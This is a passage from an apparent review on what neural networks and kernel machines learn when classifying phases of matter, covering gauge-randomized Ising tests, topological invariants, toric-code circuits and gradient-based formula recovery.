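Another test is whether a network can recognize order that the eye cannot see. In *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, Morishita and Todo (2021) drew one random sign τ for each site of a 64-by-64 Ising lattice and multiplied every configuration by this pattern. The network received s = τσ instead of the original spin σ. Even a perfectly aligned configuration then looks random, and its magnetization is close to zero. Multiplying s by τ undoes the pattern, so the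 average of τs is the new order parameter.

The task was to identify which of nine inverse temperatures, from K = 0.05 to K = 0.45, a configuration came from. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, and the best possible method 99.2%. Only K = 0.45 lies in the ordered phase. Morishita and Todo left out colder configurations because these would be nearly identical to the pattern or its opposite, which would make the test too easy. They repeated the training 1,000 times with different patterns and starting weights.

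| Network | No pattern | One pattern | Two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 21.3% | 21.5% | 18.6% |
| Convolutional | 95.7% | 94.2% | 89.4% |

As in Kashiwa and colleagues' experiment, the dense network tracked the magnetization and the convolutional network tracked the energy, but here both quantities were adjusted for the pattern.

The "randomized-gauge test" uses a fixed pattern, which only relabels the spins by swapping the names +1 and −1 at the same sites in every configuration. Despite its name, the test therefore doesn't show that the networks coped with a gauge symmetry. If a dense network classifies the original spins with weights wⱼ, the weights τⱼwⱼ give exactly the same result for the relabelled spins, where τⱼ is −1 at the swapped sites and +1 elsewhere, because τⱼ² = 1. Training usually starts from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so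 neither version has an advantage. The dense network's accuracy therefore had to be the same with and without the pattern, apart from chance. The checkerboard of an antiferromagnet is one such pattern.

The convolutional network applied the same filters everywhere, which was an obstacle because the pattern varied from place to place. It could still succeed because its next layer had a separate weight for every position. If that layer had averaged over the lattice, as many convolutional networks do, the network would have lost nearly all of the signal, because agreement between neighbouring spins meant low energy at about half the positions and high energy at the rest.

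### Reading the pattern from the weights

In the dense network, two of the three hidden units had weights whose signs followed the pattern, one of them with every sign reversed. Morishita and Todo subtracted one set of weights from the other and took the sign at each site. In more than 75% of trials this recovered all 4,096 signs correctly, apart from an overall reversal that the Ising symmetry makes undetectable. In a smaller group of trials, where the network had also failed to learn the magnetization, about 2,000 signs were wrong, which is no better than guessing.

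In the convolutional network, by contrast, each 2-by-2 filter ended up with only two weights that were not close to zero, so it compared two neighbouring spins. Four such filters are enough, two for horizontal pairs and two for vertical ones, whereas matching all four spins would take at least eight filters. The next layer's weight at each position stored whether the filter's pattern meant low or high energy there.

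Morishita and Todo used these two sets of weights to work out whether each pair of neighbouring sites had equal or opposite signs in the pattern. They got every pair right in more than 90% of trials. When the method failed, usually about a quarter of the pairs were wrong, because no filter compared neighbours in one of the two directions.

The dense network's weights would look like noise if plotted on the lattice. But when they are multiplied by τ, they all have the same sign, and the unit computes an ordinary magnetization. Weights with no visible structure are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something unfamiliar.

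### From two patterns to a new one for every configuration

Morishita and Todo also applied one random pattern to half of the data and a second, independent one to the rest. Two such patterns agree at about half of the sites, where the same weight works for all of the data. At the other sites, a weight that helps with one half of the data hurts with the other.

The trained networks relied mainly on the places where the patterns agreed. In the successful dense networks, the weights closely followed the sum of the two patterns, which is +2 or −2 where they agree and zero where they differ. The successful convolutional networks did the same with pairs of neighbours. Using only half the lattice makes the magnetization or energy noisier, which explains the lower accuracy.

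This strategy stops working as the number of patterns grows. If we decide in advance which of ten independent patterns to reverse as a whole, all ten would agree at only about eight of the 4,096 sites. A larger network could learn a separate detector for each pattern, but only if the patterns recurred often enough in the training data.

Now suppose that every configuration had its own new pattern and the network saw only the spins s = τσ. Every possible s would be equally likely, whatever the original spins were. The data would look the same at every temperature, so no network could do better than 11.1%. This is much closer to a gauge theory, where each configuration is a random member of its orbit and no fixed set of weights can undo the transformation.

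The information would return if the network also received the couplings between neighbouring sites. In the relabelled model, the energy of a pair is −Jss′ in units of the original coupling, with J = ττ′. Multiplying the two spins by the coupling between them gives

s J s′ = τσ · ττ′ · τ′σ′ = σσ′,

because each τ appears twice. The sum of these products gives the energy. Multiplying the couplings along a longer path recovers the product of two distant spins, and averaging over all pairs of sites gives m². Both of the quantities that Ising classifiers use therefore survive as gauge-invariant products.

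These products follow open paths instead of closed loops, because the spins at the two ends cancel the gauge changes there. A network would have to combine at least three inputs to find one, just as it must combine four links to find a plaquette. Morishita and Todo's test uses at most two patterns, so it shows that networks can learn a fixed gauge transformation, but not that they can handle a different one for each configuration.

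## What do classifiers of topological phases learn?

In magnets and gauge theories, a classifier can average a local quantity, such as the magnetization, the energy or the plaquette. Topological phases are harder because no local order parameter defines them. The defining quantity is either an integer computed from the whole system or a product along a loop or string that can be as long as the system. *Quantum circuit complexity and unsupervised machine learning of topological order* (Che, Gneiting and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, in which two ground states belong to the same topological phase if a shallow circuit of local operations can turn one into the other. Such a circuit can change the correlations between nearby particles, so these can vary within a phase.

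Zhang, Shen and Zhai (2017) note in *Machine Learning Topological Invariants with Neural Networks* that a topological invariant is an integer that depends non-linearly on the input and, unlike the total magnetization, doesn't grow with the system. A network that separates two topological phases has learned to compute either such a quantity or an easier feature that differs between its training classes.

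### Winding numbers of band insulators

In a band insulator, the electrons completely fill certain ranges of energy, with a gap above them. Zhang, Shen and Zhai studied one-dimensional insulators with two bands and a symmetry called chiral symmetry. The Hamiltonian at each momentum k then amounts to a vector in a plane, (h_x(k), h_y(k)), and the gap stays open as long as this vector is never zero. As k runs from 0 to 2π, the vector returns to its starting value, and the winding number w counts how many times it turns around the origin. A smooth change to the Hamiltonian can alter w only by making the vector pass through zero, which closes the gap.

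If θ(n) is the vector's angle at the nth of L equally spaced momenta, then

w = (1/2π) Σ Δθ(n),

where Δθ(n) is the change in angle from one momentum to the next, shifted by a multiple of 2π so that it lies between −π and π. A step from 350 degrees to 10 degrees counts as +20, for example, not −340. Without this shift the changes would always add up to zero, because the vector ends where it began.

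The first experiment used only the Su–Schrieffer–Heeger (SSH) model, a chain with alternating bond strengths t and t′. Its vector is (t + t′ cos k, t′ sin k), which traces a circle of radius t′ around the point (t, 0). For positive t and t′, the circle encloses the origin only if t′ > t, so w is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network with no hidden layer learned to predict w almost perfectly from 100,000 examples. But on more general Hamiltonians with winding numbers 0 and 1, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

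The network had learned a shortcut. At k = π the SSH vector is (t − t′, 0), so the sign of t − t′ identifies the phase. Networks trained on this model still classified the phases perfectly when the input contained only k = 0 and k = π.

Zhang, Shen and Zhai then trained networks on 100,000 random Hamiltonians with winding numbers from −2 to 2, for which this shortcut fails. They compared a fully connected network with 4,061 parameters and a convolutional one with 310.

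| Test Hamiltonians | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Winding numbers from −2 to 2 | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| Turns in one direction, then back again (w = 0) | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Winding numbers 3 and −3 | 22.8% | 98.2% |
| Winding numbers 4 and −4 | 1.4% | 99.3% |

The convolutional network's success with larger winding numbers suggests that it computes the formula, and its layout made this easy to check. Its first layer takes two neighbouring momenta at a time, and its second reduces the result to a single number D(n) for each pair. If the network computes the formula, D(n) should track Δθ(n). Zhang, Shen and Zhai fed it pairs of vectors with angles φ and φ + Δφ and varied both angles, which is a stronger test than looking for a correlation across test data. Apart from small fluctuations, D did not depend on φ, and it followed Δφ with the correct jump at half a turn.

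The result also explains why the network generalizes to winding numbers absent from the training data. The local angles in the new Hamiltonians cover the same range as those in the training data, so only the final sum falls outside the training range.

Much of this answer came from the design. The input was the Hamiltonian, the labels came from the winding formula, and the filters covered exactly the two momenta that appear in each term of that formula. Training had to find the function of those two vectors. Zhang, Shen and Zhai justify the layout by symmetry. Shifting all the momenta leaves w unchanged, and a convolutional network has this symmetry built in, whereas a fully connected one has to learn it.

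Later networks extended the approach. *Deep Learning Topological Invariants of Band Insulators* (2018) treats four-band chains and the Chern number of two-dimensional insulators, and its networks also accurately predict values outside the training range. In *Machine learning topological invariants of non-Hermitian systems* (2020), which covers models with complex energies, a convolutional network accurately predicted unseen winding numbers of ±4 and ±5. *Why is topology hard to learn?* (2025) writes a real-space version of the winding formula as a network and compares it with networks that have only part or none of the formula built in.

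### Vortices or magnetization?

The same sum of shifted angle differences defines a vortex in the XY model, whose spins are arrows in a plane. The sum around a plaquette is 2π at a vortex, −2π at an antivortex and usually zero elsewhere. The Kosterlitz–Thouless transition occurs at a temperature of about 0.893J. Below it, vortices appear only in bound pairs of opposite sign, and above it the pairs separate.

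On an infinite lattice, the magnetization is zero at every temperature above zero, so it can't be the order parameter. But on a finite lattice it is considerable at the transition, because it shrinks only as L^(−1/8), where L is the side length of the lattice. Doubling L reduces it by about 8%.

Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, asked whether a network would use vortices or magnetization to classify phases. They trained networks on raw spin angles, labelled by phase, for lattices with sides from 8 to 64. A dense network did poorly on the larger lattices. A convolutional network became more accurate as the lattice grew, but its estimates of the transition temperature did not follow the dependence on lattice size that theory predicts. Beach and colleagues suspected that it had learned a separate magnetization threshold for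 each size.

They tested this by training on deliberately false transition temperatures, a method that Suchsland and Wessel also applied to the Ising model. At L = 64, the network reached at least 98.5% accuracy for every false temperature below the true one. A threshold on the magnetization could do this, because the magnetization changes steadily throughout the cold phase. Accuracy dropped for false temperatures above the transition, where the magnetization is always small. A threshold on the energy should have stayed accurate there too, so the drop is indirect evidence that the network uses the magnetization.

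When the input was the vorticity of each plaquette instead of the raw angles, the estimates did move towards the correct temperature as the lattice grew. As Beach and colleagues point out, the network could have achieved this by adding up the squared vorticities, which are close to zero in the cold phase, without detecting vortex pairs separating. With false labels, the network trained on vorticity also did best near a temperature of 1.0J, above the true transition.

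Finally, they designed a network that could compute vortices from raw angles. Four filters subtract neighbouring angles around each plaquette, a fixed function shifts the differences into the correct range, and one more filter adds them up. Ordinary layers then classify the result. They trained it in three ways:

- With the filters fixed at the correct weights, the network had the highest loss of the three on lattices smaller than L = 16, and the lowest above L = 32, or about 1,000 spins.
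- With the correct weights only as a starting point, it kept computing vortices on the larger lattices but abandoned them on small ones.
- With random starting weights, it never found vortices on a lattice of any size. The values in the layer meant for vorticity did not cluster at multiples of 2π.

The vortex solution is therefore stable on large lattices, but ordinary training does not reach it. Training from a random start failed even though the network already contained the shifting function and had only 20 filter weights to learn, apart from biases.

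By contrast, Zhang, Shen and Zhai's network learned nearly the same formula with no such function built in. The labels probably explain the difference. Their network was trained on winding numbers, which no simple quantity predicts for general Hamiltonians. The XY labels give only the phase, which the magnetization predicts well on any finite lattice.

### Quantum loop topography

A Chern insulator carries no current through its interior, but a voltage across it drives a current at right angles along its edges. The Hall conductivity, which is the ratio of this current to the voltage, equals e²/h times an integer called the Chern number. For electrons that don't interact, Kitaev expressed it as a sum over triangles of lattice sites:

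σ = (e²/h)(1/N) Σ 4πi P_jk P_kl P_lj S_jkl.

P_jk is the quantum correlation between sites j and k, N is the number of sites, and S_jkl is the area of the triangle jkl, with a sign given by its orientation. Changing the phase of the electron's wave function at one site multiplies one correlation in the triangle by a factor and another by its inverse, so the product of the three stays the same. These closed products are therefore gauge-invariant, like Wilson loops.

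Zhang and Kim (2016), in *Quantum Loop Topography for Machine Learning*, used such products as a network's input. For each site, they listed the products around all small triangles with a corner at that site. They took each correlation from a single Monte Carlo step instead of averaging, which saved computing time but made the numbers noisy. They trained a network with ten hidden units on a 12-by-12 lattice, using data from one point deep in the topological phase and one in the trivial phase.

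When the input was only which sites held an electron, the network classified almost everything as trivial, except at the exact point where it had been trained on topological samples. With triangles as input, it was more than 99.9% accurate deep in both phases, and its classification switched at the known transition.

The network trained on an ordinary Chern insulator had not learned a general test for topology, though. It classified as topological only about 1% of samples from a fractional Chern insulator, in which the electrons interact strongly. It needed new training to recognize that phase. A network trained only on square lattices also failed on honeycomb lattices, but training on both lattices fixed this.

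To find out what such a network computes, Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim (whose spin-liquid network seemed to combine plaquettes into larger loops) trained a version with rectified units. One hidden unit often had nearly all the influence on the output. Its weights were large and about equal across the lattice for the imaginary parts of the smallest triangles, and close to zero for larger triangles and all real parts.

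The decision rule could then be read off directly, and it showed that the network had learned a noisy, shortened version of Kitaev's formula. On 144 sites, the network classifies a state as a Chern insulator when these imaginary parts add up to about 9 in magnitude. Each triangle has area 1/2, so this sum contributes (4π/144) × 9/2, or about 0.4, to the Chern number, which is 1 in the topological phase and 0 in the trivial one.

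Most of that formula was already in the input, so training only had to select the useful triangles from a longer list and add them with equal weights. Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim acknowledge that their interpretation of the network worked because the inputs were well chosen and they already knew the formula. Zhang and Kim argue that choosing inputs this way is practical because single-site data don't contain the necessary information in a usable form, and calculating the full response at every point of a phase diagram takes too long.

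The method gave less insight where the formula was unknown. A Z₂ topological insulator has no net Hall current, but electrons of opposite spin flow in opposite directions along its edges. Its invariant is known in general only as an integral over momentum, which is hard to apply to a disordered material. Zhang, Ginsparg and Kim multiplied the triangle products by spin components and trained a network that reproduced the known phase diagram. This time all the hidden units contributed substantially, and the researchers could not extract a formula. They suggest that studying the weights further might lead to one.

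For the Z₂ spin liquid, Zhang, Melko and Kim started from the toric code. Its quantum spins sit on the links of a square lattice, and its energy is

H = −Σ A_s − Σ B_p.

B_p is the product of the Z components of the spins around a plaquette, as in the Ising gauge theory, and A_s is the product of the X components at a site. An excitation with A_s = −1 at a site is called a spinon, and one with B_p = −1 on a plaquette is called a vison. Carrying a spinon once around a vison reverses the sign of the quantum state.

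The network's inputs, short crossing strings of operators, reflect this property. Much as before, the stated reason for using them is that large loops are hard to measure precisely, while a network can learn from many small, noisy ones. Scanning 3,939 points in the phase diagram took about four hours of processor time.

### Why one measurement can hide loop order

A researcher studying a real quantum system has to choose what to measure. Measuring every spin of a toric-code ground state in the Z basis gives a random string of +1 and −1 in which the product around every plaquette is +1. This string is a zero-temperature configuration of the Ising gauge theory. The operator A_s flips the spins on all the links at a site, so it acts as a gauge transformation, and the ground state is a superposition of all members of a gauge orbit. The Z measurement yields one member and destroys the information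 about the superposition.

Measuring quantum bits, or qubits, in a single basis can miss the difference between two states. Suppose one source prepares two qubits in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, while another prepares either 00 or 11 at random with equal probability. In the Z basis, both sources give 00 and 11 half the time each, so no classifier of these results could distinguish them. They differ in the product X₁X₂, which is always +1 for the superposition and random for the other source. Measuring both qubits in the X basis would reveal this product but not Z₁Z₂.

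Applying two gates before the measurement solves the problem. A controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1, and a Hadamard gate then swaps X and Z on the first qubit. The first bit now gives the value of X₁X₂ and the second gives the value of Z₁Z₂. The superposition always gives 00, while the coin toss gives 00 or 10 equally often.

Measuring each qubit in a basis chosen at random from X, Y and Z also gives access to both kinds of product, but only rarely. On average, all four qubits of a plaquette are measured in the right basis in one run out of 81, and all the qubits of a 16-qubit loop in one run out of about 43 million.

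### Training a circuit and a network together

Hoffmann, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid quantum-classical neural network for sample-efficient recognition of topological phases*, trained a circuit to make this kind of change of basis. They simulated the surface code, a version of the toric code with open edges, on up to 25 qubits. The state passes through a shallow circuit with adjustable gates, and a small classical network then classifies the measured bits. The best prediction for each string of bits is the same ratio of probabilities that Arnold and Schäfer used for Ising configurations. The classical network can only approach the accuracy of this prediction, but the circuit can raise that accuracy by making the strings from the two classes easier to tell apart.

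A strong enough magnetic field turns the topological phase into a trivial one with nearly all spins aligned. Hoffmann and colleagues left this phase out of training because a network could recognize it by its magnetization. They trained the network to distinguish topological ground states from a mixture of unentangled states, for which every bit string is equally likely whatever the circuit does.

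Training the circuit reduced the single-measurement error from about 23% to 1.6%. A classical network trained on randomly chosen bases had an error of 23.3%. It needed 50 measurements of each state to misclassify fewer than 0.01% of random unentangled states, while the hybrid network needed 7.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that their network learned genuine topological features, but a classifier could pass this test without using both kinds of loop. The magnetic field acts on the Z components, so it leaves the Z products at +1. On 25 qubits there are 12 such products, and a random string satisfies all of them with probability 1/4,096. A classifier that measured every qubit in the Z basis and checked these products would therefore have an error of at most 0.012%. It would not detect topological order, because it would also accept a classical mixture of the same strings or a state with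 all spins aligned.

A second, harder task is to distinguish the surface code from another topological phase that also lacks a local order parameter but behaves differently under a symmetry. The hybrid network had a single-measurement error of 8.9%, compared with 28.4% for the classical network.

The circuit's layout came from prior knowledge, since it reverses the steps of a known circuit that prepares the surface-code state. With the right gate settings, it would undo the preparation exactly and reveal every X and Z product at once. Training started from random settings and did not find the right ones. Its best run on the first task had an error of 0.7%, while the exact reversal would give 0.002%. Hoffmann and colleagues name less problem-specific circuits as a goal for future work.

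In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Recognizing Quantum Phases*, Scarato, Knörzer and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a superconducting processor with a 4-by-4 surface code. They tested it on the zero-field ground state with each of the 48 possible single-qubit errors, and on 100 random unentangled states. Accuracy exceeded 85% with one measurement and reached 99% when they averaged ten. The network thus tolerates some broken products, unlike Carrasquilla and Melko's strict, hand-built model for the Ising gauge theory.

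What a network learns is less clear when the trivial phase is magnetized. In *Quantum Data Learning of Topological-to-Ferromagnetic Phase Transitions*, Aktar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) trained a quantum circuit to separate the topological and magnetized phases of the toric code on small lattices. They left field values between 0.2 and 0.4 out of the training data and estimated that the transition on an infinite lattice occurs at 0.2518 ± 0.026, close to the accepted value of about 0.25. This agreement doesn't show that the circuit detected loops, because any classifier that is right on the training range must switch its answer between 0.2 and 0.4, and standard simulations locate this transition using the magnetization.

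### String order in trapped ions

Sadoune, Pogorelov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning symmetry-protected topological order from trapped-ion experiments*, used a support vector machine rather than a neural network to recover explicit formulas from laboratory data. They studied symmetry-protected phases, whose states can be turned into an unentangled state by a shallow circuit only if the circuit breaks a symmetry. The signature of this order is a string, a product of operators along a stretch of the chain.

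One experiment used chains of five qubits prepared at 21 settings, on both sides of a transition. Each chain was measured 500 times in each of the 243 combinations of the X, Y and Z bases. Every product of a given number of operators was estimated from these results, and the machine assigned weights to the products. To characterize a phase, the machine was trained to tell that phase's data apart from random data.

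In the trivial phase, single X operators were enough. In the protected phase, the machine found nothing in single operators or pairs. With products of three, it picked out

G_j = Z_j X_{j+1} Z_{j+2}.

The longer products it selected were overlapping combinations of these. For example, G₁G₂ is proportional to Z₁Y₂Y₃Z₄, because the product of X and Z on the same qubit is proportional to Y. Short strings combine into longer ones, as plaquettes combine into larger Wilson loops. Sadoune and colleagues extended the pattern to strings of any length and obtained the string order known from theory. A second experiment, on chains of three spins with three states each, gave the corresponding string for that model on two different machines.

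The inputs contained no preferred string, so the researchers built less of the answer into them than with quantum loop topography. But the chains were too short to test long strings, and G_j is also one of the terms in the model's energy. The data show that the machine learned the building block of the string order, but extending this result to long strings is an extrapolation.

Listing every product also takes much more computation on larger systems. On 25 qubits there are just over a million products of four operators. Low-order products may often be enough for classification. *Towards Interpretability of Neural Quantum States* (Döschl and Bohrdt, 2026) cites earlier work in which products of up to four spins sufficed to classify toric-code phases. Writing down the quantum state itself can require much higher orders. In the paper's own calculations, the ground state of a 16-spin Ising antiferromagnet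 needed products of all 16 spins.

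## How can one tell which quantity a trained classifier uses?

Researchers can inspect every weight of a trained network, but when there are thousands, this rarely reveals which physical quantity the output depends on, so they rely on indirect evidence. The experiments described so far used four kinds of evidence, and each leaves different alternatives open.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
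|---|---|---|
| The output correlates with a known quantity Q | Quantities unrelated to Q | Any quantity that changes with temperature much as Q does |
| Accuracy drops when the network can combine fewer inputs | That the remaining inputs are enough for full accuracy | Which of several sufficient quantities an unrestricted network uses |
| A formula reproduces the output | Quantities that give different outputs on the same data | Formulas that agree on those data, or that the search could not express |
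| The network classifies altered inputs on which Q and a rival disagree | The quantity that predicts the wrong answer | Quantities that also fit the answers on the altered inputs |

Correlating the network's output with a quantity is the weakest of these tests, because the magnetization, the energy and Wilson loops all change with temperature, and so does the output of any good classifier. Suppose two quantities A and B each equal t plus some noise, where t depends only on temperature and the two noises are independent. If t has a variance of 1 across the data and each noise has a variance of 0.01, the correlation between A and B is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, even though it is zero at any single temperature. A network's output could therefore correlate strongly with the magnetization even if the network didn't use it.

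Comparing configurations at a single temperature removes this effect, but the magnetization and the energy still fluctuate together. Altering the inputs separates them better. For example, Suchsland and Wessel's cold lattices with domain walls had low energy but almost no magnetization. Similarly, Carrasquilla and Melko's altered gauge configurations separated plaquettes from large loops, and adversarial gauge transformations separate gauge-invariant quantities from gauge-dependent ones.

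For Ising spins, flipping a single spin also works as a test. If a classifier's output depends only on m, flipping any up spin in a given configuration must change the output by the same amount, because each such flip lowers m by 2/N. If the output depends on the energy, the change depends on the spin's neighbours. Flipping a spin with four aligned neighbours raises the energy by 8J, while flipping one with two aligned and two opposed neighbours leaves the energy unchanged.

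### The gradient criterion

For inputs that vary continuously, the gradient gives the same information for all inputs at once. If the latent prediction f depends on the input x only through a quantity Q, then f(x) = φ(Q(x)) for some function φ of one variable, and the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = φ′(Q(x)) ∇Q(x).

φ′ is a single number at each x, so it can change the length of the gradient but not the line it lies along. The gradient of a classifier that depends only on Q is therefore parallel to the gradient of Q everywhere.

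Wetzel uses the converse to identify Q. If the gradients of f and Q, scaled to length one, agree at every point of the data region, then f = φ(Q) for some invertible function φ. The proof constructs φ by integrating the gradient along a path. It assumes that both f and Q are continuously differentiable and that the data fill a bounded region without holes. The method can't distinguish Q from Q³ or exp(Q), which encode the same concept.

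The proof also requires the points sharing a value of Q to form one connected set, a condition Wetzel does not state. Let x and y run from −1 to 1, let Q = x², and let f equal x² for positive x and 2x² for negative x. The gradients of Q and f point the same way everywhere. But Q is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, where f is 1 and 2 respectively, so f is not a function of Q. Similarly, a network that gave a downward magnetization twice the score of an equal upward one would pass the gradient test for m².

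The criterion could show whether Wetzel and Scherzer's full-lattice SU(2) classifier used the Polyakov loop or the average plaquette. If it used only the Polyakov loop, its gradient with respect to every spatial link would be zero for changes that preserve a² + b² + c² + d² = 1, whereas if it used the average plaquette, the gradient would be nonzero for some spatial links.

Gradients are less reliable for Ising spins. The functions s₁s₂ and s₁s₂ + s₁² differ only by a constant on actual spin configurations, because s₁² = 1, but their gradients, (s₂, s₁) and (s₂ + 2s₁, s₁), point in different directions. Two networks could therefore classify every configuration identically and still fail to match under the gradient criterion, so flipping spins is a safer test for such data.

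### Searching for a formula with the right gradient

Wetzel's method, first released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, searches for a formula whose gradient has the same direction as the network's. The simplest test has two inputs and a label that records whether x₁² + 2x₂² exceeds 1. At the point (1, 0.5), the gradient of this expression is (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one.

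Suppose that the network's latent prediction is 3 ln(x₁² + 2x₂²). At the point (1, 0.5), its gradient is (4, 4), which scales to the unit vector (0.71, 0.71). The quantity x₁² + 2x₂² has the gradient (2, 2) there, which scales to the same vector, so the logarithm and the factor of 3 don't affect the comparison. A wrong candidate such as x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2, 1), which scales to (0.89, 0.45), and the squared distance between this vector and the network's is 0.10. The search minimizes the average of this squared distance over the data.

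Wetzel trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 10,000 points, removed the final sigmoid, and calculated the gradient at each point, excluding those where the network was almost certain of its answer. A genetic algorithm then built formulas from the inputs, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and exponentials, repeatedly modifying those that fitted best. The algorithm returned a list of formulas of increasing length and accuracy, and the correct one was often at the point in the list where the error fell most steeply.

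In six tests with two to six inputs, Wetzel counts four exact recoveries and two good approximations. In one of the approximations, the search replaced a division with a subtraction. The method doesn't recover the classifier's threshold, because constants have no gradient, but a one-dimensional fit can find it afterwards.

A seventh test shows that a formula fitted to the labels can classify the data correctly without describing the network. One class had both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ above 1, and the other had both below 1, so either product could separate the classes. A genetic search that fitted the labels directly found x₁x₂. The gradient search found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and the network's latent prediction correlated strongly with this sum but only weakly with either product alone.

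Ising data have the same ambiguity, since a classifier could use either the magnetization or the energy. But none of Wetzel's tests used lattice configurations, and even the smallest useful patch of the SU(2) lattice has 32 inputs. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) extends the method to individual neurons inside a network and tests it on conserved quantities and matrices.

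### Kernel machines

Another approach is to train a model whose formula is readable from the start. The support vector machines that Ponte and Melko used for the Ising model are an example. Such a machine compares a new configuration S with the training configurations Sᵢ:

d(S) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(Sᵢ, S) + b.

The label yᵢ is +1 or −1, training determines the numbers αᵢ and b, and the kernel K measures how similar two configurations are. Ponte and Melko used K(S′, S) = (S′·S)ᵏ. For two spins and k = 2, this is

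(s₁′s₁ + s₂′s₂)² = 2 + 2(s₁′s₂′)(s₁s₂),

so the decision function d is a constant plus a coefficient times s₁s₂. On a lattice, a kernel of degree k gives a weighted sum of products of k spins, and one can calculate every coefficient from the trained machine.

Ponte and Melko trained machines to distinguish zero-temperature from infinite-temperature configurations of the two-dimensional Ising gauge theory on a 5-by-5 lattice. Kernels of degree one, two and three did no better than guessing, but the degree-four kernel approached 100% accuracy as the training set grew. It had 600 large coefficients, and the rest were near zero. That number equals the lattice's 25 plaquettes times the 24 possible orders of the four links in each.

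Training had to single out the 25 plaquettes from the 230,300 ways to choose four of the lattice's 50 links. But the plaquettes are the only closed loops with four links on this lattice, so once Ponte and Melko had chosen degree four, gauge symmetry left no other useful products. Larger lattices needed many more training configurations.

They also studied an Ising model with equal numbers of up and down spins, where m is zero in every configuration and cannot identify the phase. At low temperature the spins separate into two bands, one up and one down. The quadratic machine found coefficients close to a known order parameter,

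S = (1/L⁴) Σ sₐs_b [cos(2π(a₁ − b₁)/L) + cos(2π(a₂ − b₂)/L)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of sites a and b, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark their horizontal and vertical positions. This measures how strongly the spins follow a single wave across the lattice. The machine still found it when Ponte and Melko labelled the data with a transition temperature of 1.85J or 2.05J instead of 2.269J.

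The ordinary quadratic kernel works only for orders that are linear in the spins, as *Learning multiple order parameters with interpretable machines* (2018) points out. Many magnets with three-dimensional spins have more complicated order. For example, the spins can line up along a common axis with half pointing each way. Their average is then zero, but the average of the squared component along that axis is greater than 1/3, its value for random directions.

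Greitemann, Liu and Pollet (2018), in *Probing hidden spin order with interpretable machine learning*, designed a kernel for such orders. The kernel averages products of n arrow components over the lattice, then squares the overlap between two configurations' lists of averages. They tested it on simulated magnets with three perpendicular arrows at each site.

For a magnet with the symmetry of a tetrahedron, the decision function was noise at n = 1 and n = 2 and followed the true order parameter at n = 3. Only products of three different arrows had significant coefficients, all equal in weight, so one could read the order parameter from them. The pattern was already visible with 300 training configurations. For the symmetry of an icosahedron, the machine needed products of six components. The resulting formula contained the golden ratio, which Greitemann and colleagues estimated as 1.61784,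 compared with the exact 1.61803.

The method also works for phases defined by constraints such as the plaquette rule in the Ising gauge theory. In *Identification of emergent constraints and hidden order in frustrated magnets*, Greitemann, Liu and colleagues (2019) recovered explicit local constraints for several spin liquids, which are phases without conventional magnetic order.

### Correlator networks and TetrisCNN

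Neural networks can be made readable in a similar way. *Correlator Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) introduces a network whose filters multiply pixels in pairs, triples and larger groups. The network averages these products over the snapshot and passes the averages to a simple classifier. The classifier's weights show whether pairs or larger groups matter, and the filters show which positions those groups involve.

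A correlator network has difficulty with order that spans the system because each filter covers only a small patch. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) gives this as the reason for replacing the convolutions with a transformer, which can relate distant pixels directly. Cybiński and colleagues add that someone still has to inspect a correlator network's filters by eye.

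The network TetrisCNN produces formulas. Each branch applies 32 filters of one shape, passes the results through rectified units, combines them at each position and averages over the lattice. Each branch outputs a weighted sum of spin correlators, and a small ordinary network classifies the snapshot from these outputs.

The training loss includes a penalty λ|z| for each branch output z. Cybiński and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for a single site and multiplied it by 100 for each added site, which gives 0.1 for a pair, 10 for a group of three and 1,000 for a full 2-by-2 block.

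In the Ising-type atom array, only the single-site branch survived. The September 2026 paper also analyses a second experiment, with 42 atoms in a 6-by-7 array. A field initially holds the spins in a checkerboard of up and down along the Z axis. As the field weakens, the spins develop ferromagnetic order in the XY plane. Each snapshot measures all the spins along either X or Z, so the researchers paired X and Z snapshots taken at the same point in the experiment.

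Several automatic methods placed the transition at about 0.625 microseconds, and this time defined the labels. TetrisCNN then classified 93.54% of the validation snapshots correctly. Three branches stayed active. One computed the magnetization m_X along X, and the other two mainly computed products of Z spins, averaged over nearest neighbours (N) and diagonal neighbours (D). A quadratic surface in the three branch outputs reproduced 99.84% of the network's classifications. In terms of the spins, it is approximately

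0.68m_X² + 0.21m_X + N − 0.81D + 0.35 = 0.

In the starting checkerboard, N = −1, D = 1 and m_X is close to zero, so the left side is about −1.46. Once the checkerboard has disappeared, N and D are small and the left side is positive.

The network seems to detect mainly the loss of the starting pattern. Most of its accuracy did not come from m_X², which is closely related to the accepted order parameter for this transition. A network trained only on Z snapshots reached 91.19% accuracy, compared with 70.28% for one trained only on X snapshots. A linear rule that used only N and D reproduced about 96% of the full network's classifications. The m_X² term matters near the transition, where including it reduced the formula's disagreement with the network from 3% to zero.

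The term 0.21m_X changes sign when every X spin flips, so perfectly symmetric data would not explain its presence. Cybiński and colleagues mention that measurement errors made the average of m_X slightly non-zero, which might explain the term. An ordinary network could rely on the same errors without anyone noticing.

### Relevance propagation and influence functions

Two other methods analyse an ordinary network after training. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. The total stays the same at every step.

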